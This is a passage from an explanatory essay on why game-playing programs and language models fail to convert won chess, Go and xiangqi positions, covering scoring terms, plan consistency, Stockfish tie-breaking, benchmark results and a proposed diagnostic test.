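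Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. An analysis program that gives away points when it is ahead would be a poor guide to the best move. Smith reports that KataGo handles handicap games well and doesn't suffer from "slack play", the Go players' term for carelessly losing points. Smith compares slack play to Leela's trolling in won chess positions.

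The term also affects training. AlphaZero-style Go programs usually resign hopeless training games to save time, but KataGo plays them to the end with less searching. In a position that is already won, the network learns little from the result, but it can still learn from the margin which moves were better. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final margin and the owner of each point on the board. In comparison runs, Wu found that these predictions made learning more efficient. This finding supports predicting the margin, but not necessarily having the search try to increase it.

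### Would rewarding material work in chess?

Smith proposed a similar reward for Leela, in which a win with more material left would be worth slightly more than a win with less. Checkmating a bare king with two queens would score higher than checkmating with a single rook while the opponent still had many pieces. Smith also suggested making a win on move 20 worth more than a win on move 197, which is a form of discounting.

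A participant called Deep Blender objected to the first idea. In Go, the player with more territory wins, so extra territory can never make a win less likely, but in chess a player can have more material and still lose. In a game posted in OliverBr's thread, for example, Leela gave up a bishop for a pawn on move 18 against the program Komodo 11 and did the same with its other bishop three moves later, but Komodo still resigned on move 55.

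The objection applies most strongly to rewarding material during the game, which would discourage sacrifices like these. Smith's proposal counts only the material left after a win, so a sacrifice that leads to mate would still earn the full value of the win. If the reward for material were small enough, every win would remain better than every draw.

But it could still make a program slower. Suppose White can give mate at once but also has three pawns that could become queens. Promoting them first would earn a larger reward, but each extra move would give White another chance to blunder or allow stalemate. Extra queens make stalemate more likely because they cover more of the squares the enemy king could move to. Go has no mate to postpone, and points gained before the end help decide the game.

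A reward for extra material would help in some won positions. SOLIS left its pawn on c7 for 38 turns, and such a reward would have favoured promoting it. But with a queen against a bare king, every winning line ends with the same material, so the winning moves all score the same again, as they did in Samuel's checkers ending.

Smith also suggested using thinking time as a chess equivalent of komi. When one side gets far ahead in a training game, the program could give the other side more time for the rest of the game. The leading side would learn to finish the win against tougher resistance, and the trailing side would learn to set traps. Unlike a reward for material, this would leave the value of each result unchanged.

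### Does a faster win matter?

Some chess players consider it a problem when Leela fails to win a decided game, but not when it wins slowly. A win on move 200 earns the same point as a win on move 50, so a program that wins slowly is still doing what it was trained to do. They argue that Leela would learn to win quickly if tournaments gave more points for short wins, and that people who want to save computing time should stop a decided game and record the win.

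The usual reply is that the two can't be separated, because a program that plays a hundred pointless moves will sometimes reach a position where its opponent can find a draw. Recording a win early only hides the games the program would have failed to win.

Both sides agree that a draw is worse than a win, so their disagreement is about how often delay causes a draw. At the error rate that Haque and colleagues measured for the strong Leela network with search, the network would lose only about 0.3% of its wins over a hundred extra moves, so the fifty-move rule is a stronger reason for it to finish quickly than the risk of error.

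Winning quickly therefore has some value for a program that can still fail to win, but usually much less than the win itself. That is a reason to prefer a small bonus for speed that applies only when the win is nearly certain. Heavily discounting later wins throughout the game would encourage the program to take risks long before it reached that point.

Deep Blender suggested that valuing quick wins more highly might also help a program discover more tactics during training, but added that this would not be worth much if it made the program win less often.

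Some chess players have proposed making speed matter by tightening the rules instead. A program that is far ahead could treat the fifty-move limit as a 25-move limit, and lengthen it again if it finds no win. Houdini, an older chess engine, had a similar setting. It worked better for analysis than for play, because the engine could enter a lost position that it had wrongly scored as an early draw. Limiting the change to clearly won positions would reduce this danger. Another proposal is to use stricter limits only in training, like those in the Thai game makruk, where the number of moves allowed depends on the pieces left. The network would then learn from games in which shuffling turns a win into a draw much sooner.

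## Keeping to one plan from move to move

A program can finish a won game without preferring faster or larger wins, as long as it chooses one sound plan and keeps to it. If the plan forces mate in five, the game ends within five moves. A program that keeps switching between two such plans may never give mate, even though every move it makes belongs to a sound plan.

### A corridor with two exits

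Suppose a program is in the middle of a corridor, with an exit five steps away at each end. Both exits win, so both directions score 100% from every tile, and tiny prediction errors determine which way the program goes.

If the program keeps going in the direction of its first step, it gets out in five steps. Suppose instead that after the first step it continues in the same direction with probability p and otherwise turns round. Then

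average number of steps = 5 + 20 × (1 − p) / p

When p is 50%, every step is a coin toss and the program needs 25 steps on average. It needs 11.7 at 75% and 7.2 at 90%, so even imperfect consistency removes most of the delay. A program that turns round 90% of the time needs 185 steps.

A program that always makes the same choice on the same tile can do even worse. Suppose prediction errors give each tile a random but fixed direction. If the middle tile points left and the tile to its left points right, the program walks back and forth between the two forever. It gets out only if the middle tile and the next four on one side all point to the same exit. The probability of this is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16. The move counters in the input of Ruoss and colleagues' network partly protect it against such loops.

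A program can keep to a plan without calculating how far away the exits are. If one exit is two steps away and the other eight, it may take the longer route, but it still gets out. The plan does have to be sound. If a wall blocks one end, a program that never turns round can get stuck there, so it also needs a way to detect that its plan has failed.

### Letting Stockfish break the tie

Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for won positions to their program. The program checks whether the network predicts a win percentage above 99% (a lead of about 12.5 pawns) for each of its five best moves. If Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one that Stockfish ranks highest. Otherwise it plays the network's top move.

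This makes the program more consistent without giving it any memory, because Stockfish's search distinguishes shorter mates from longer ones. In the corridor, this is like counting the steps to each exit. From the middle, both exits are five steps away. After one step left, the left exit is four steps away and the right exit is six, so going left is now better, and each further step left increases the difference.

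In the game where the network chose a mate in 5 over a mate in 3, Stockfish would have ranked the mate in 3 higher if both moves were among the network's top five. After Black's reply, White would have had a mate in at most 2, which Stockfish would again have ranked above any slower mate. If Stockfish hasn't found a mate, it can compare the moves by their centipawn scores.

The rule doesn't cover every won position. If four moves force mate but the fifth-best move only draws, the network chooses among the four without Stockfish. Stockfish also can't play a move outside the top five. Suppose 25 moves win, only five of them bring mate closer, and the network ranks all 25 at random. There is a 29% chance that none of those five is in the top five, and the program then makes no progress that turn.

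### Does the program still play without search?

The program is notable mainly for playing without search, so an obvious objection is that it uses another program's search to finish its games. The post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* mentions such criticism, including an essay by Yoav Goldberg, but does not describe the problems as severe.

Ruoss and colleagues call indecision and blindness to repetition "two minor technical issues" and their remedies "workarounds". As they say, a program needs some access to the game's history to recognize repetition. They say the same of solving indecision, but in their own remedy Stockfish breaks the tie from the current position alone.

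This is a good objection to the claim that the program plays whole games without search. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the network evaluates positions well, because Stockfish chooses a move only after the network has found five moves that win easily. The researchers describe the rule as part of the program's play against people and other programs, so their puzzle results probably don't depend on it.

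The paper and its appendices don't report how often Stockfish chose the move or how the program performed without this help, so the published results don't show how many wins the rule saved. The guide to the code that Ruoss and colleagues published explains how to run the puzzles and the tournament, but doesn't mention the rule.

A later DeepMind program doesn't need Stockfish during play. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. For each position, the network lists moves with their win percentages and can then name one to play. It was trained to name the move Stockfish had chosen, so it could learn to break ties as Stockfish does. The labels for Ruoss and colleagues' best-move network,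 by contrast, didn't favour shorter mates.

Schultz and colleagues say the extra step lets the program finish games even when several moves have equal values, but their main results don't compare the program with a version that lacks this step. The program was rated 2923, against 2926 for Ruoss and colleagues' program on the same scale, but these ratings measure overall strength rather than how reliably each program finishes won games.

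Another version of the network writes out a short search before it chooses a move. Its search examples didn't teach it to find the quickest win, and it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The researchers therefore stopped its games once either side was at least 12 pawns ahead. Its rating shows how well it reaches such positions, but not whether it can win them.

### The ratings against people and programs

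Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had a Lichess rating of 2895 from 174 games against people and a rating of 2299 from 228 games against programs. They gave three possible explanations for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. Chess masters who studied the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop after White moved a pawn to g4.

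The rating against people is also hard to interpret. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) thought that the human opponents in the seven published games were not that strong, and guessed that 2895 on Lichess might correspond to about 2500 over the board. One of the researchers, replying to *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, said that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. These results suggest that the program was strong against people, but they don't make the two ratings comparable.

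The 596-point gap does not measure how much indecision hurt the network's results either. Stockfish was already helping to finish games against both groups, so neither rating shows how the network would have done alone. The gap is also too large for lost wins to be a likely explanation. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 596 points above its opponents scores about 96.9%. If the network would have reached that score with 96.9% wins and 3.1% losses, indecision would have to turn about 97% of those wins into draws, or 48% of them into losses, to bring the score down to 50%.

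Researchers could measure the downside directly with the kind of test used for Leela's moves-left bonus, switching the Stockfish rule on in half of the games.

### Other ways to stay consistent

Under the Stockfish rule, a program recalculates the best continuation on every turn. A program can also keep information from earlier turns and use it to continue the same plan. The table compares four ways to do this.

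| Method | What the program keeps | When it reconsiders | If the first plan was wrong | Used in real programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored line | The moves it expects both sides to play | When the opponent plays something else | It may follow the line into a mistake | Partly: engines reuse old results but usually check them |
| Reused search tree | Visit counts and average results | As new results come in | Old visits can delay a change of move | Yes |
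| Switching threshold | The current plan and its score | When another plan is better by a set margin | The margin may prevent a change | Proposal |
| Recent positions as input | The last few positions | On every turn | The network may treat bad moves as a sign of a good plan | Yes, in AlphaZero and Leela |

### Storing the planned line

A search finds a likely continuation as well as a move, so the program can store that line and follow it until the opponent departs from it, which may happen quickly. A mate in 5 includes four replies by the opponent. If the program predicts each one correctly 70% of the time, the opponent follows the whole line in only 24% of games.

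To prepare for every defence, the program would have to store a tree of moves. If the opponent always has five legal replies, a mate in 5 requires up to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 stored moves.

Storing the length of the mate is much simpler. If the program has proved a mate in 5, it can force mate in at most 4 after its first move, whatever the opponent replies. When the opponent leaves the expected line, the program can search until it finds a mate that short. This helps engines that skip branches and can miss a mate they found earlier.

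Chess engines already keep many results from one turn to the next. A post in the forum thread *Time Management and Move Selection* gives the example of an engine that usually searches 20 plies deep. Each side has made one move since the last search, so the stored results cover the first 18 plies of the next one. Only depths 19 and 20 require new work, so the engine starts with its old conclusions and checks them further ahead before it moves.

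Engines can also save time by playing an "easy move" with little further search. Rasmus Althoff's engine guards against blunders in such cases by comparing the score with the range of scores from its previous turn (*easy move?*, 2018). If the score rises by 300 centipawns, for example, the engine searches normally because the apparent gain may not be real.

A check like this can't catch every mistake. If the stored line ends in a stalemate that the search overlooked, the score may stay high until the last move, and the opponent has every reason to follow the line. A program that reconsiders only when the opponent does something unexpected will then draw the game.

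Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous* describes a chess engine that generates a whole line of moves at once, evaluates it and rewrites parts of it. Such an engine could keep its line for the next turn and change only the moves that no longer fit.

### Reusing the search tree

After each move, a program using Monte Carlo tree search can keep the part of the tree below the current position, with its visit counts and average results. Schultz and colleagues did this, but it reduced their network evaluations by only 5–10%.

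Reusing the earlier search helps most when that search found one continuation to be better than the others. It helps little when moves are tied, because the old visits follow the network's priors just as the new ones do, and those priors don't necessarily favour the move that continues the earlier plan.

Old visits can also make a mistake harder to correct. Suppose a program plays the move with the most visits, and one move already has 300 from the previous turn. If the program has time for only 250 more visits, a move with no earlier visits can't overtake, however good its results are. With 400 more, the new move can overtake only if it gets at least 301 of them. The problem is worse when the program keeps a large tree and adds only a short search.

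### Switching only for a clear gain

The program can also change plans only when the new one scores better by a fixed margin. Suppose two plans are equally good, but their predicted scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The new plan will score higher half the time, but it will lead by more than 0.3 points only 1.7% of the time. Requiring a 0.3-point margin would cut the average in the corridor from 25 steps to about 5.3. A real chess position may offer many alternatives, so the program would need a larger margin to get the same effect.

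The program would also need a way to identify which move continues its plan. In a corridor, that move is the next step in the same direction. In chess, the program would need a stored line or a specific goal, such as promoting a certain pawn. A network that only scores individual moves has neither.

The greatest danger is that the margin might make switching impossible. If the current plan scores 99.5%, no other plan can be better by a full percentage point. A program with a one-point margin would therefore keep a useless plan while its score stayed at 99.5%, perhaps until the fifty-move rule ended the game. The program also needs a time limit. If a plan to win in five moves hasn't won after five moves, the program should look for another one, whatever the scores are.

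### Giving the network recent positions

A network can learn to continue a plan if its input shows what happened on earlier turns. David Wu, who developed KataGo, explains why in a comment quoted in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, using the example of a hallway with a lever at each end. One lever is good and the other bad. The network can't tell which is which, but a search can find out by simulating the result of pulling them.

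If the search chose to walk left on the previous turn, that is evidence that the left lever is the good one, so the network should favour going left again. The next search can then spend most of its time on straight routes rather than lines that turn back. In a five-step walk, only two of the 32 possible sequences of left and right steps are straight.

The network's output is only as reliable as the earlier search. If that search finds the good lever 90% of the time, a step to the left raises the chance that the left lever is good from 50% to 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the network favors the wrong lever because of the earlier move, and the new search has to correct the error.

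In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) showed that recent moves can strongly affect Leela's choices. In the test position, Black had just moved a knight to c6, where it protected b4. White then advanced a pawn to d5, which allowed Black to move a bishop to b4 and win White's queen. The network gave the bishop move a probability of 19.3% when it received the earlier positions along with the current one, but only 0.31% with the current position alone.

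Leaving out the earlier positions also changed the move Leela played. After searching about 2,000 positions without them, it played the losing pawn move, whereas it castled when they were included.

Cooke then changed Black's previous move. When it was a pawn move to a5, which also protected b4, the network gave the bishop move a probability of 18.4% with the history and 0.74% without it. When it was a knight move to g6, which did not protect b4, the probabilities were 0.06% and 0.12%. Cooke concluded that the network used the history to identify squares that had recently gained protection, and favoured moves to those squares.

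Another participant objected that Leela had always trained with earlier positions, so removing them put the network in an unfamiliar situation. A fair test would require a second network trained without them. Cooke's results therefore show that Leela uses the earlier positions, but not that they make it stronger.

The chess network of Monroe and Chalmers also receives the seven previous positions and a marker for repetitions. The researchers estimated its rating from 1,000 games against Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which was rated 2299. Their network was rated 2347 when it chose a move directly and 2385 when it compared the positions after each legal move. But the two networks also differ in design and training, so the earlier positions may not explain the higher ratings.

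Adding earlier positions to the input of Ruoss and colleagues' network would probably not have stopped it from switching between winning plans. The training labels give every move that forces mate 100%, whether or not it continues the previous plan, so training would not have taught the network to use the history to choose between them.

Leela's network learns from the moves its search chose in training games. It can learn to continue a plan if the search usually did so, but it can also learn to shuffle if the games contain a lot of shuffling. In Cooke's thread, Chris Whittington suggested that a network might use its history to recognise that it was making progress or "going nowhere". Leela already had this history when users complained about its aimless endings, so the history alone was not enough to make it finish won games quickly.

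## Language models in won positions

A language model can write down a plan in words and reread it on the next turn, which chess networks like Leela's can't do. In principle, it could write out a mate in five and follow it to the end. But in the most detailed test so far, language models failed to win most won positions. Far more of these failures came from miscalculation than from indecision between winning moves.

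### The XiangqiBench test

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a set of 119 xiangqi (Chinese chess) endgames taken from classical Chinese collections. In each one, Red moves first and can force checkmate. Pikafish, a strong xiangqi engine derived from Stockfish, found the mate in 117 positions, and a search limited to moves that give check found it in the other two. The researchers also checked every position by hand. The mates take between 3 and 11 plies, with a median of 9 (five moves by Red and four by Black).

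Most of the positions are races. In 106 of them, Black could also force mate if it were Black's turn, so Red has to keep making threats that Black must answer.

The language model plays Red, and Pikafish plays Black with an 18-ply search. The model wins by checkmate or by stalemate, which in xiangqi is a loss for the side without a legal move. It fails if it loses, resigns, keeps making illegal moves or hasn't won after 40 plies. Threefold repetition also counts as a failure, unless Black caused it by checking on every move, in which case Black loses.

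In the main setting, the model sees the board and a list of legal moves after every move. It can write notes and try out lines of up to eight plies on a separate test board. It has to supply Black's replies itself, so the test board shows whether a line is legal but not whether Black would reply that way. In a restricted setting, the model sees the board only once and has no test board.

Twelve models played each position three times in each setting, for a total of 8,568 games. The table shows the five most successful models. The last two columns refer to the main setting.

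| Model | Games won, main setting | Games won, restricted setting | Positions won at least once | Positions won all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 14.0% | 46 of 119 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.4% | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2% | 2.8% | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3% | 0.8% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8% | 0.0% | 6 | 2 |

The other seven models each won less than 1% of their games. Newer models have come out since, so these percentages probably no longer reflect what language models can do. The game records are still useful because they show how the models failed.

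### Finding the first move and winning the game

In the main setting, the models began with Pikafish's preferred move in 26.1% of games, compared with the 3.3% expected from choosing legal moves at random. But they won only 13.9% of the games that began with this move, and 0.8% of the others. Gemini found the move in 45.1% of its games and won 22.1%, while GPT-5.5 found it in 42.9% and won 9.0%.

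The win rate also fell quickly as the mates got longer. Averaged over the twelve models, it was 11.1% for mates in 5 plies, 6.1% for 7, 2.9% for 9 and 1.8% for 11. Each extra move by Red cut the win rate nearly in half. The survival formula would give this result if the models had about a 45% chance of going wrong on each extra move. Chai and colleagues discuss a similar formula but note that the errors aren't independent and that the wins cluster in certain positions.

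Few of the XiangqiBench games dragged on the way games do when a program shuffles. Of the 4,106 failures in the main setting, 3,124 ended with Black winning on the board and 756 with the model resigning. Another 142 ended because the model gave no valid command or used too many commands. Only 84, or 2%, ended in a repetition or at the 40-ply limit. Half of the failed games were over within six plies.

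The models also won quickly. Of the 178 games they won in the main setting, 142 lasted exactly as long as the mate the researchers had on record. These figures slightly overstate how well the models played, because 39 of the 178 wins came from the two positions Pikafish could not load, where a simpler program played nearly all of Black's moves.

These results suggest a failure to calculate. In 81 positions Black was threatening mate in one, and the model's first move didn't stop it in 23.8% of those games. By contrast, SOLIS, from Hamara and colleagues, failed by leaving its pawn unpromoted when nothing threatened it.

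XiangqiBench is a poor test of whether models are indifferent between winning moves. Its positions seldom offer many winning moves, and a wasted move in a race usually gives away the win. The models were also told to keep the attack forcing and not to "dawdle". A model that calculates well when it has to could do well here even if it plays aimlessly in chess with a queen against a bare king.

### Writing out the whole line

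In one of the positions, Red can force mate in three moves. Red moves a horse from h4 to g6, and Black's king has to go from e7 to f7. Red then sacrifices a rook on f8, which Black has to capture with a horse. This clears the way for Red's cannon to move from i9 to f9. A cannon attacks by jumping over exactly one piece, so it mates by attacking the king over the horse that captured the rook.

Qwen 3.7 Max tried out all five plies on the test board before its first move, and the game followed them exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried out the remaining three plies after Black's first reply and won the same way.

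DeepSeek V4 Pro also started with the horse move and got the same reply. It then moved the rook to e8 instead of f8 and wrote that this gave check. The move did not give check, and Black mated. DeepSeek had overlooked a mate in two rather than chosen between two winning moves, and its false claim of check suggests that it had misread the board.

Qwen's plan worked partly because both of Black's replies were forced. In most games, Black soon departed from the line the model had written. In 1,677 cases where a model tried out a legal line and then played the line's first move, Black's actual reply differed from the one in the line 49.3% of the time. If every reply carried the same risk, Black would follow the line through all four replies in a nine-ply mate only about 7% of the time.

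Many of the lines the models tried out were illegal. Single-ply lines were legal 96.3% of the time, but only 37.4% of lines with five to eight plies were legal throughout.

A legal line can also be a bad plan. In two games from another position, Gemini tried out a legal line before its first move. In one game it played the line's first move, changed the third move, and won. In the other it played the first move of a different line and eventually resigned.

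Chai and colleagues tested whether trying out lines on a test board helps by having Gemini and GPT-5.5 replay positions that each model had won before. Without the test board, Gemini's win rate fell from 48.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.5's from 39.7% to 25.4%, though only GPT-5.5's drop was statistically significant. Removing the test board did no further harm when the models no longer saw the game board after every move. The models could write notes in every version of the experiment, so it doesn't show whether rereading an earlier plan helps.

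### Losing track of the board

The restricted setting seems to test whether a model can remember the board. The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, and 27.6% of games ended because the model made too many illegal moves or gave no command.

Some of this drop came from confusing instructions, which described the normal opening position although the game began from an endgame. On the first turn, 70.5% of the rejected moves would have been legal only in the opening position. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited more than 300 of their 357 games without making a move.

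The replayed games had clearer instructions and were free of a software fault that had reported "no check" after every move in the original games. With no test board and only one look at the position, Gemini won 41.7% of these games and GPT-5.5 won 38.1%, close to their results with full information. Losing track of the board therefore doesn't explain most of the two strongest models' failures, but it may matter more for the weaker ones.

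Results on chess puzzles suggest the same. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 559 puzzles, listing the legal moves for each. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55.4% and gave illegal or unreadable answers 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% and gave illegal answers 0.5% of the time. Jev 1.13 can only choose from the list, so it made no illegal moves, and it solved 7.3%.

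Most of these failures probably come from poor calculation, since the models were given the position. But a legal answer, such as DeepSeek's losing rook move, doesn't prove that a model has read the board correctly. The puzzles also provide little evidence about indifference, because each requires a single best move.

### Draws in whole chess games

Whole games give a model more chances to reach a won position and then shuffle its pieces without making progress. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), language models available in February 2026 played chess against each other, with 40 games for each pair. The models received the position and all earlier moves but no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it attempted four illegal moves in a row.

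Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating. Against most opponents, Stockfish's estimate of Gemini's winning chances rose during the game and approached certainty near the end. This suggests that Gemini usually kept its advantage, but doesn't show that it finished quickly. The ratings don't distinguish between keeping an advantage and finishing the game either, since they count every draw as half a win, whether the game was level or one side had been a queen ahead.

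The illegal moves are clearer evidence. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was leaving the king in check. Weaker models therefore seem to lose track of the board, or of which moves are legal, as the game moves away from familiar openings.

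*LLM CHESS* (2025), an older study, shows how much such errors can affect results. In it, language models played against an opponent that chose its moves at random. DeepSeek R1 scored 32.3% and completed 62.4% of its games without interruption. Combined with versions of GPT-4.1, it scored 62.9% and completed every game. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 41.9% to 78.9% in a similar combination. Many of the missing wins were therefore due to interrupted games rather than the choice between winning moves.

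*LLM CHESS* also sorts draws into stalemate, insufficient material, fivefold repetition and the move limit, but these categories don't show whether either player had been winning. For example, a player who repeats moves may be giving up a win or avoiding a loss.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives examples of programs that seek draws. In it, language models wrote chess engines and improved them after seeing the results, but did not choose the moves. Claude Opus 5 changed its engine to treat a draw as a lead of 1.2 pawns whenever it was at least 2.5 pawns behind. One game in which the engine was losing by that much ended in stalemate, which saved half a point.

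Claude Fable 5 made its engine value a draw more highly as a move limit approached, from 0.6 pawns at ply 170 to 9 pawns at ply 280. At 9 pawns, the engine would choose a draw over playing on with an 8-pawn lead. It might then give up a won position because of a deliberate rule about the move limit, not because it scored several winning moves equally.

### A test that separates indifference from inability

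A better test would start from endings in which many moves win and the defender has no threats, such as king and queen against king. A tablebase could then be used to check after every move whether the position is still won and whether mate is closer. Garrido Merchán did this for the networks that a language model had written, after computing the tables from scratch and comparing them with published results.

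These two checks are necessary but not sufficient. The queen network always passed the first check and often failed the second, but it also had no way to calculate beyond the next move. A language model with the same results might be unable to find the quick mate, or it might be able to find it but not play it.

Researchers could tell these apart by showing the model each position where it wasted a move, in a fresh conversation, and asking for the fastest win. They could also ask it where the pieces are and whether its move gives check.

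| Keeps the win | Gets closer to mate | Finds the fast win when asked | Describes the board correctly | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | Rarely | Usually | Yes | Indifference among winning moves |
| Nearly always | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Failure to calculate a way to finish |
| Often not | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Failure to calculate, including blunders |
| Often not | Rarely | Rarely | No | Losing track of the board |

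Suppose a model wastes 500 moves in won positions, and the researchers then ask it to find the fast win in each of those positions. If it finds 450, most of the waste comes from indifference to speed, whereas finding only 50 would mean that most comes from inability to find the fast win. The researchers would need to ask about each position several times, because a model's answers vary. They could also tell the model in some games that faster wins score more. This should speed up an indifferent model much more than one that can't find the mate.

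The same test could show whether written plans help. In half of the games, the model would keep its notes from earlier turns. In the other half, the researchers would delete the notes and show the model only the current position and the moves played. If the notes help the model stick to one plan, it should waste fewer moves when it has them.

The test would need many moves to measure rare errors. Even if a model made 3,000 moves without giving up a win, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. But the cost is manageable. Lesort and colleagues paid $9.16 per thousand answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and at that price, one answer for each of the 144,508 queen positions that Garrido Merchán checked would cost about $1,300.
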